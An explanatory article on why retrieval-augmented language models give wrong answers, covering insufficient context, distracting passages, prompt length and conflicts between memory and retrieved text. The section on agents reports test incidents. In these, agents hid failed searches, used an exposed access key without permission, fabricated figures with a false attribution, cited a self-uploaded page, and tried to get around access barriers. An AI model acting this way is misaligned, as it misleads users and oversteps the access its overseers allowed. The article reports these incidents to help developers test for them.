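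Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. Partial evidence can also make a guess more likely to be right without making it reliable. Suppose a model answers whenever its estimated chance of being right is at least 30%. Without documents, its chance is 5% on each of 100 questions, so it declines them all. On-topic passages supply some plausible names and raise the chance to 40%. The model now answers all 100 questions and gets about 60 wrong. Its estimates were accurate, but its threshold for answering was too low for a user who needs to rely on the answers.

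### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace that low threshold to how developers train and test models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that if a model fits its training text well, its rate of false answers will be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Retrieval can help with this problem by supplying the page that states the fact.

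Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a poor guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. A developer who trains a model to score well on these tests also trains it to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

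They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 deducts one point for an error, and a target of 0.9 deducts nine.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's closed-book SimpleQA runs, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%. With one point deducted per error, o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4. A system that declined every question would score 0, higher than both. Neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty, and the models might have abstained more often if the instructions had included one.

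Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models with search and retrieval. Their argument about grading holds whether a model's information comes from memory or from a web page. Search can reduce the number of uncertain answers, but when an answer is still uncertain, a guess scores better than an abstention. They give an example of a system that would not hallucinate, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Most retrieval systems include the lookup but leave out the "I don't know" reply.

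### Abstaining, answering from memory or searching again

If the evidence is missing, the simplest policy is to abstain, which prevents false answers but also discards correct ones. In Joren and colleagues' tests, models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the context was insufficient, and this policy would have discarded all of those answers. That may be a small loss for a legal brief, since the lawyer could not have verified them from the retrieved text, but a shopping assistant that refused that often would annoy its users.

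Selective answering makes this trade-off adjustable. Joren and colleagues used logistic regression to compute a score from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. For the open model Gemma, they got this estimate by sampling 20 answers and asking the model to judge them repeatedly. For proprietary models, they asked for a probability in a single prompt because repeated queries cost too much. The system abstained when the score fell below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and should raise accuracy on the questions that remain.

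Adding the sufficiency label generally worked better than using the model's confidence alone. On HotpotQA, it raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma at the strictest settings, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right overall, the label didn't help. The label could be wrong for questions like these because FLAMe checked the text in 1,600-token chunks and called the context sufficient if any one chunk was, so it could reject a context whose answer depended on facts in two different chunks.

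The researchers also tried training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. Many of the retrained models answered more questions correctly, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With Mistral 3, retraining could raise the abstention rate but reduce the number of correct answers. A separate threshold is easier to control, because changing it doesn't alter how the model writes its answers.

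A system can instead answer from memory and label the answer as such. This preserves the correct answers a strong model can give without search, but the user gets no passage to check, and the memory may be out of date. Generating this answer in a fresh run, without the failed search results, may work better. In Kim and colleagues' study, such results seemed to keep Llama from recalling some of what it could recall without them. A fresh run requires an extra generation. The label also has to be accurate, and people may have no way to check whether the model used the documents.

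Of these choices, only searching again can find the missing evidence and so produce an answer the user can check. It takes time and money, and each round adds text that may contain more distractors. Checking sufficiency first would limit the extra searches to the questions that seem to need them.

### What search agents repair

A search agent takes this option repeatedly and can change its query each time. For the question about *Claudine's Return*, it can look up the film's cast and then search for the actress by name. Each search then needs only one passage, which largely avoids the limit Weller and colleagues proved on combinations. The agent can also try "spectacles" after "glasses" fails.

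Retrying searches can greatly improve an agent's chance of finding everything it needs. If a retriever finds each of four necessary passages 80% of the time, it has a 41% chance of finding all four. With two independent attempts at each passage, the chance of finding each one rises to 96% and the chance of finding all four rises to 85%. In practice the attempts aren't independent because they search the same collection, and no number of queries will find a page that the collection doesn't contain.

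The agent also has to decide when to stop. Questions in BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, have five or more conditions, and an agent may settle for a candidate that meets only four. Joren and colleagues suggest using their sufficiency labeller to decide whether to retrieve more, though they did not test this. Its error rate would matter more in an agent than in a single search, because each check is another chance to stop too soon. Suppose that five searches in a row return insufficient text. If errors were independent and as common as in the 115 labelled pairs, Gemini would wrongly approve at least one of the five contexts 32% of the time, and FLAMe 65% of the time. Errors on the same question are probably related, which would lower these figures, but developers should still measure early stopping over whole runs. Requiring the agent to list a passage for each condition would make unsupported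 conditions easier to see.

### When an agent hides a failed search

An agent may also give an answer that conceals that its search failed. OpenAI measured this in a test with a missing search tool, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly revised version of the test, also at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. The improvement was smaller for the cheapest models, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

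These ratios show clear progress, but not how often a user would meet the problem. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions its products include to prevent such deception, so the rate in ChatGPT may be lower. A company that builds its own agent on the model may need to write similar instructions. An unavailable tool is also a relatively obvious failure, and a model that reliably reports it may still not notice that a search which ran normally returned only three of the four facts it needed.

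Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes two incidents from OpenAI's internal testing in which agents had working tools. One agent, looking for earnings figures in a California county, used an exposed access key without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, and then invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source. The other agent correctly identified lakes larger than 5 million square metres but couldn't supply the web citation the task required. It uploaded its answer to the internet and cited its own page.

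OpenAI chose these cases because they were concerning, so they don't show how often such cases occur. The lakes case exposes a gap in automated citation checks. HalluHard's judge tests whether a source exists and supports the claim, and the agent's page would pass both tests while adding no evidence. A checker would also need to verify who published the page and whether it existed before the agent started work.

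An agent that keeps looking may also try to get around restrictions on what it can read, as in the unauthorised use of the key. OpenAI tested how models responded to barriers such as "access denied" errors in simulated office work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that might have stopped some of the attempts. Even so, a developer who tells an agent to keep searching should also specify where it may look and when it must give up.

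A team can test for all of this with its own documents by taking questions the system answers correctly, removing the supporting passages from the collection and asking again. Any answer the system gives must now come from memory, a guess or a source the team overlooked. The team can count how often the system discloses that the evidence is missing. Removing only one of several necessary passages tests whether the system treats partial evidence as sufficient. Disabling the search tool, or having it return nothing, tests whether the system reports the failed search in its final answer.

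## When irrelevant passages distract the model

The model can get a question wrong even when the search finds the answer. On the ACME question, it may have the 3% figure in its context and still report another quarter's growth.

When a developer adds passages to a prompt, some are near misses, which are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, and others are unrelated to the question. All of them make the prompt longer, and they may leave the useful passage in the middle. Any of these changes can lower accuracy, and each needs a different fix, but early experiments often varied several at once.

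### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how much Maria spends on soap in a year if each $8 bar lasts two months. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model applied the ten months to Maria's soap and answered $960.

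When prompted to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with irrelevant text added. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added text was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was about something else. Each problem had about 40 altered versions, and Codex solved every version of only 6% of the problems. Although this is a strict standard, it shows that a single correct answer was little evidence of the model's reliability.

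Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Generating 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%, but required about 20 times as much computation for generation. These figures are mainly of historical interest because current models are far better at arithmetic. However, later studies of retrieval also found that irrelevant text does the most harm when it is on topic.

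### Near misses

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Noise* that a model's accuracy falls when it is given passages that a retriever ranks highest but that don't contain the answer. In their example, someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse and the retriever returns a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse.

Some near misses are much more harmful than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They take a question *q* and a passage *p*, having first used software to exclude any passage that contains or implies the expected answer. They then tell the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

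$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A score near 0 means the model almost certainly declines, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers. The score takes little compute because it requires only the probability of one fixed reply, with no text generation. But a model may ignore the instruction and answer from parametric memory, which would give even a harmless passage a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since memory should raise all of those scores by a similar amount.

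They also tested whether the score predicts errors when the model has the correct passage. Seven open models answered questions from Natural Questions with the correct passage, either alone or beside one distractor. Distractors that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 6 to 11. Adding one distractor reduced the accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 81.1% to 75.2%, a net loss of about one correct answer in fourteen.

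When asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The correct passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to call the connection a popular misconception. That distractor scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, but across many passages the models mostly agreed on which ones were more distracting.

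Passages that name a wrong answer seem to do more harm than passages that only share the question's topic. Amiraz and colleagues had a model write four kinds of distractor. Passages that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average, and passages that only discussed a related topic were the least. Related text can also help by making the question clearer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), for example, Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When the prompt followed a sentence about the language spoken in Russia, the top completions shifted to words such as "Spanish".

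Amiraz and colleagues also found that the higher a retriever ranked a passage without the answer, the more distracting that passage tended to be, and that adding a reranker made the top five more distracting still. This is a selection effect. A strong retriever removes the irrelevant passages that the model could easily dismiss, leaving those that look most like answers. Better search can still improve the system, because it finds the right passage more often, but the improvement may be smaller than the retriever's scores suggest. This could be one reason why *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found almost no correlation between ranking quality and faithfulness.

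### Random documents

More surprisingly, Cuconasu and colleagues also reported that adding documents drawn at random from Wikipedia improved accuracy by up to 35%. They suspected that the extra text kept the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the tokens in the context, from concentrating on too few of them. If the effect were general, developers could improve accuracy by padding their prompts with unrelated text.

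In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and then examined the setup. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut every reply off at 15. It also left out the formatting that chat models normally receive. Truncated and malformed replies made up a substantial share of the errors. When Mazuryk and colleagues relaxed these constraints and allowed 100 tokens, accuracy without random documents rose. The benefit of adding random documents disappeared for several newer models and shrank considerably for Llama 3. The random documents had probably improved the form of the replies more than the models' ability to find the answer.

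Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, found the opposite effect when they added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones and gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions. With a basic retrieval system, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 22% at matching code changes to their descriptions, and from 72% to 47% at checking claims made in conversations. Its accuracy on simple coding questions, most of which it could answer without any documents, barely changed.

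These drops may have a simpler explanation than the difficulty with irrelevant information that Nguyen and colleagues propose. The model scored about the same as it did closed-book on the same two tests (21% and 47%), as if it had received no useful text. At least one of the systems in the study cuts its retrieved text to 4,000 tokens, and the documents in the code test average more than 250,000 characters, so the random documents may have pushed the useful ones out of the prompt. A developer who sees a drop like this should check that the useful documents are in the final prompt before concluding that irrelevant ones distracted the model.

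### Position and length

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report the best-known result on position in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage around. The others were the highest-ranked passages without the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. With several passages, its accuracy was highest when the right one came at the beginning or end. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

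One possible cause is that most language models process text in order, so if the question comes last, they process every passage before reaching it. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the question both before and after the material. In an artificial task of looking up a random string in a list of 300 pairs, this raised one model's worst score from 45.6% to 100%. It made little difference with real questions and passages, so processing order cannot be the main cause there.

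Training seems to matter more. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on long texts, where a short segment at any position could hold the answer, significantly reduced the loss of information from the middle. The shape of the curve also varies. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with the most recent text, and that in long prompts they often did better with the middle than the start.

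With only a few passages, position may hardly matter. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave the small model Flan-T5-XL five passages per question. It answered 55.7% of questions correctly when the relevant passages were at the end, 54.5% when they were at the beginning and 53.9% when they were in the middle. Putting the strongest passages last, next to the question, is a reasonable default. A team can check whether order matters by shuffling the passages and counting how many answers change.

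A long prompt can lower a model's accuracy even without distracting content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the necessary facts at the start of a prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. To check that the model could still find the facts, they had it copy them out in a separate run. When filler from a collection of essays brought the prompt to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, about as often as with short prompts, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%.

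Du and colleagues then removed the distraction by replacing the essays with blank spaces. In a further test, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which changed only the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also fell by up to 20% when the spaces came before the facts and the facts were right beside the question, so distance cannot be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues link the losses to a position bias that models acquire in training.

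Larger models were much less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on the exam questions, and still added the numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics and lost 3.9 on the exam questions. Tens of thousands of spaces are an unusual input, and a model may handle ordinary long prompts better.

### Separating topic from length in newer models

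Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, compared near misses with random documents of similar length. They used 270 questions, each answerable from one long document, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The random documents were near misses for other questions, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they matched the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

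| | Source alone | 2 near misses | 2 random | 4 near misses | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Two near misses lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random documents did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random documents did. The difference is statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results are pooled (p = 0.016). Four near misses also significantly lowered grok-4.3's accuracy compared with the source alone, while gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy hardly changed in any condition.

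These effects are small, and Luo and colleagues ran each test only once. The prompts with near misses were also slightly longer than those with random documents, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers told the models to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lacked the answer, and the grader counted such replies as wrong. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from models needlessly declining to answer, which is less dangerous to a user than a false answer.

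The results still suggest that near misses remain a problem as models improve. They lower accuracy in two of the three models, while unrelated documents and added length have little effect. The effect of position is harder to judge because Luo and colleagues did not vary it systematically. The three models are the newest in any of the distraction studies discussed here, but they are not the strongest now available, so the loss in the best current systems could be even smaller.

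A team can run the same comparison on its own collection, using questions whose source passage is known. It can test each question with the source passage alone, then add the highest-ranked passages that lack the answer, and then replace those additions with equally long passages retrieved for other questions. If only the highest-ranked passages lower accuracy, better selection should help. If both kinds lower it by the same amount, the prompt is probably too long.

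### Choosing how many passages to retrieve

Most of these effects depend on *k*, the number of passages in the prompt. Suppose, as an invented example, that going from 5 to 20 passages raises the chance that the answer is present from 70% to 82%, but lowers accuracy when it is present from 90% to 76%. If the system fails whenever the answer is missing, its overall accuracy is the product of the two:

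$$0.70\times0.90=63\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.82\times0.76\approx62\%$$

The retriever has improved by 12 points, but the system is slightly worse. The model now gets about 20 of every 100 questions wrong even though the retrieved passages contain the answer, up from 7. To break even at 20 passages, the model would have to answer at least 0.63/0.82, or about 77%, of questions correctly when the answer is present.

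If the model can sometimes answer without the right passage, the larger *k* looks worse than before, because the model would have answered some of the 12 extra questions correctly anyway. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly without that passage, a rate within the range Joren and colleagues measured for insufficient context. Overall accuracy is then 75% with 5 passages and about 70% with 20.

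The effect of retrieving more text varies with the task. In Liu and colleagues' test, going from 20 to 50 passages improved accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude 1.3, even though the retriever kept finding more answers. Nguyen and colleagues raised *k* from 10 to 500 for several systems, including HyDE, which has a model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for text that resembles it. HyDE's accuracy rose from 62% to 65% on general questions but fell from 40% to 24% on olympiad mathematics.

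A developer should therefore measure, at several values of *k*, how often the retrieved passages contain the answer and how often the model answers correctly when they do. Overall accuracy alone would not show whether the 63% in the example came from poor search or from distraction.

### What the repairs gain

The table gives the results of four repairs as percentages of correct answers. The gains show whether each repair worked in its own setting, but they can't be used to rank the repairs because the tests and models differ.

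| Repair | Model and test | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing *k* for each question | Flan-T5-XL, MuSiQue | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| Choosing *k* and reranking with a language model | Flan-T5-XL, MuSiQue | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| Training on hard distractors instead of reranked passages | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Copying out the evidence before answering | GPT-4o, long-document questions | 68.4 | 72.4 |

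Iratni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a question needed two, three or four facts, and set *k*, the number of passages retrieved, to that number instead of the usual five. Accuracy fell on MuSiQue, was almost unchanged on a second test and rose by about two points on a third. Better predictions would not have solved the problem. With a simpler retriever, even retrieving the correct number of passages for every question gave 12.8% accuracy on MuSiQue, compared with 14.1% for a fixed five. Retrieving only two passages for a question that needs two can miss some of what it needs, because the right passages are not always ranked first and second.

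The approach worked better when a language model chose the passages from a set of candidates and the classifier set only their number. Accuracy then rose by 2.2 to 4.1 points on all three tests. When the language model also decided how many passages to keep, accuracy on MuSiQue was 17.1%, slightly lower than with a fixed five. Even a perfect reranker would have reached only 21.6% on MuSiQue, so distractors explain only a small part of the failures there. Flan-T5-XL is an old model that is easily distracted, and a single distractor cut its performance on two-step questions by more than 26%. A stronger model would probably gain less from removing distractors.

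Some researchers train the model itself to resist irrelevant passages. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. Amiraz and colleagues report that the training mixed relevant passages with irrelevant ones sampled from the top search results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors also improved arithmetic reasoning, including on problems unlike those in the training data.

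Amiraz and colleagues trained language models on 800 questions, each with five passages. Half of the prompts contained one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half contained five distracting passages. Compared with training on the ordinary output of a retriever and reranker, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.4 points. The gain came entirely from questions whose answer was missing from the context, where accuracy rose from 19.9% to 32.0%. When the answer was present, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 59.8%.

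The training therefore seems to have taught this model mainly to fall back on parametric memory when the passages didn't help. That may suit a general assistant, but it doesn't help a model that has the right passage and uses the wrong one. It also produces more answers that a reader can't check against a passage. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better. When the passages contained the answer, it was more accurate after this training than after either kind of ordinary training on three of the four test sets.

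Du and colleagues' repair addresses prompt length by having the model first copy the relevant evidence out of the long prompt, then answer from a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. On school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's largest gain was the four points in the table, on documents totalling 32,000 tokens. On an easier set of questions, it gained less than two points at most of the lengths tested. The method needs a second call to the model, and any fact missing from the copy is unavailable when the model answers. The model can also copy a near miss, so a system that uses this repair should store the copied text with each answer to let a reviewer see whether the model selected the wrong passage or misused the right one.

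## When the model answers from memory despite the retrieved text

A model may give an answer it learned in training even when the right passage is the only one in its context. If an editor corrects a page and the retriever returns the new version, the user may still get the old answer. A disagreement between the context and parametric memory (what the model learned in training) is one kind of knowledge conflict. This kind is hard to study in ordinary use because the two sources usually agree, and when they agree, the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used.

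### Changing the answer in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a method called entity substitution to make a passage contradict what a model had memorized. They took questions that the model answered correctly from a passage, replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, and asked again. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", they changed the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered "Germany", which it could only have got from memory.

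They summarised the results in a single figure, the memorization ratio. If the model gives the original answer on a share *m* of the questions and the substitute on a share *c*, the ratio is

$$\frac{m}{m+c}$$

The ratio leaves out all answers other than the original and the substitute. If a model gave the original answer 10% of the time, the substitute 30% and something else 60%, its ratio would be only 25%, even though it followed the passage just 30% of the time. Other answers were common in these experiments, so the raw shares are worth reporting too.

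Longpre and colleagues' main model was T5, which they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on Natural Questions. Its ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the fine-tuning data, and 1.5% on those whose answers did not. Much of the model's reliance on memory therefore came from fine-tuning on the same answers. The ratio also rose with model size and when the passages used in fine-tuning were less relevant, presumably because the model had learned to rely less on passages that were often useless.

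Adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, though accuracy on the training questions fell by six points. However, a model trained this way will also follow a passage that is wrong.

Entity substitution can make a passage contradict itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that names London as the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington D.C." may be responding to the remaining clues as well as to its memory. To avoid this, they had ChatGPT write a new passage in support of each false answer and used a second model to check that the passage supported it. They also dropped questions where the tested model changed its answer after reading its own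 account of the facts, since its memory of those facts was not firm.

Large models readily followed these coherent passages. On PopQA questions, when two passages contradicted the model's memory, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%. But when a third passage supported its memory, GPT-4's ratio rose to 50.3%, even though two of the three passages still contradicted it. Something similar could happen when a search returns two corrected pages and an outdated one that matches the model's memory.

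### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested both whether models follow altered passages and whether they resist them. A model could do perfectly on either test alone by always copying the context or always ignoring it. The researchers used GPT-4o to write over 1,200 questions from web pages, covering drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. They then altered the answer on each page by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. The replacement names ranged from plausible to absurd. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

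The table covers cases where either the model's closed-book answer or the page was right, but not both. Figures are percentages, and the remaining answers matched neither source.

| | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: followed the page | Page right: kept memory | Page right: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
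| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

The models kept a wrong answer despite a correct page in only 4% to 7% of cases. Most were far more likely to replace a right answer with a false one from the page. Claude Opus was the best at judging when to keep its own answer. It kept 58.5% of its right answers but only 4.2% of its wrong ones, a gap that a general preference for memory would not explain.

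For models that reveal token probabilities, Wu, Wu and Zou measured confidence as the average token probability of the closed-book answer. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the rate at which models followed the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also followed the page less often the further its value was from their own answer. This tendency gives some protection against absurd errors but little against subtle ones, and it could presumably lead a model to reject a true but surprising figure.

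Models sometimes answered incorrectly even when given a correct page. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% without a page to 94.1% with the correct one, but reached only 86.3% on drug doses. When Claude Opus's memory was wrong, it used the correct page in 90.1% of cases, but in only 77.8% when four related documents were added, mostly because it gave more answers that matched neither the page nor its memory.

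Wu, Wu and Zou also tried choosing between the closed-book answer and the grounded one by comparing how confident the model was in each. Models are nearly always confident when they have a document, so the best version first ranked each probability against others of the same kind, closed-book or grounded. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It adopted about two-thirds fewer false answers from pages, but it kept wrong answers from memory about four times as often. By these figures, the method improves accuracy only if the page is the wrong source to trust in at least a quarter of conflicts, and in a well-maintained collection that share should be much lower.

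### What later replications found

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated an earlier entity substitution study on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, the models answered from memory 24% of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. A model can have a low rate without following the context, because it may have no answer in memory to give. The smaller models, for example, could not name any of the book authors in the test even without conflicting context.

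Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the context's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' findings. The effect of a subject's fame was less consistent. Most models relied more on memory for countries that people write about often, but the two largest Qwen3 models did not.

Small changes to the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. In Qwen3-14B, starting the answer with "Of course, the capital of" instead of using a question-and-answer format changed the share of memory answers by 95 percentage points. A developer therefore cannot rely on a published rate, even for the same model, if the product's prompts are worded differently. The later stages of training had no consistent effect across models. They lowered the share of memory answers by an average of 12.7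 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 percentage points in one version of Ministral-3.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a partial rerun of *ClashEval* on Llama-3.1-8B. In that rerun, a decoding method designed to strengthen the influence of the context did well on the original pages but scored 12 points below ordinary decoding on the altered ones.

### Recall and copying inside the model

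A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" from memory, the early and middle layers attach stored facts to the token "Poland", and later layers carry "Warsaw" to the last position, where the model chooses the next token. If the context gives London as the capital, attention heads can also copy "London" to that position, making both answers candidates for the next token.

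Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's state into next-token probabilities, as if it were the last layer, to find where one candidate answer becomes more likely than the other. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured how much recall contributes when the answer is also in the context. They used about 1,200 prompts on well-known facts. For each one, they ran the model normally, then ran it again with part of the text scrambled so that the answer became less likely. In a third run they kept the text scrambled but restored one internal state *h* from the normal run. The indirect effect of that state is the amount of probability that the answer *y* recovers:

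$$\text{IE}(h)=P(y\mid\text{scrambled},\,h\text{ restored})-P(y\mid\text{scrambled})$$

A large effect at the subject of the question, such as "Poland", indicates that the model is recalling the answer from memory. When Ghosh and colleagues added a context containing the answer, this effect fell about tenfold in Llama-2 7B and about 35-fold in Phi-2, a smaller model. They also blocked attention from the subject to the last position, which lowered the probability of the answer by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2 without a context, but by less than 5% with one. They concluded that the models take a "shortcut" and copy the answer from the context instead of recalling it.

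The experiment shows that a model largely bypasses recall when it can copy the answer from the context. It can't show which source a model follows when the two conflict, because the contexts never contradicted what the models knew.

Copying can also fail. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises research in which some attention heads lose the retrieved information during generation, and some feed-forward networks add so much recalled information that it overwrites the context. Switching off the heads responsible for recall may not solve the problem, because changing a single head may not reliably push a model towards either memory or the context. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which a head that promoted memory in one prompt promoted the context in another, after only a slight change in the conflict.

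### When memory or context prevails

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of when models answer from memory despite the retrieved text reach different conclusions because they test models in three different situations. If the model sees a single document, the coherence of the text matters most. If the model's own answer is also an option, how well it learned the fact matters most. If the instructions specify which source to use, they can outweigh both factors.

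To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 PopQA questions, each with a sentence stating a false answer. In one condition, the sentence simply came before the question. In another, the model had already answered closed-book, and the next message announced that a new source disagreed. A further test on 100 questions told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence:

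| | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it almost every time. Knowing the subject made little difference for most models when the document's false sentence appeared alone. But after GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it switched to the document's false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of questions about popular ones.

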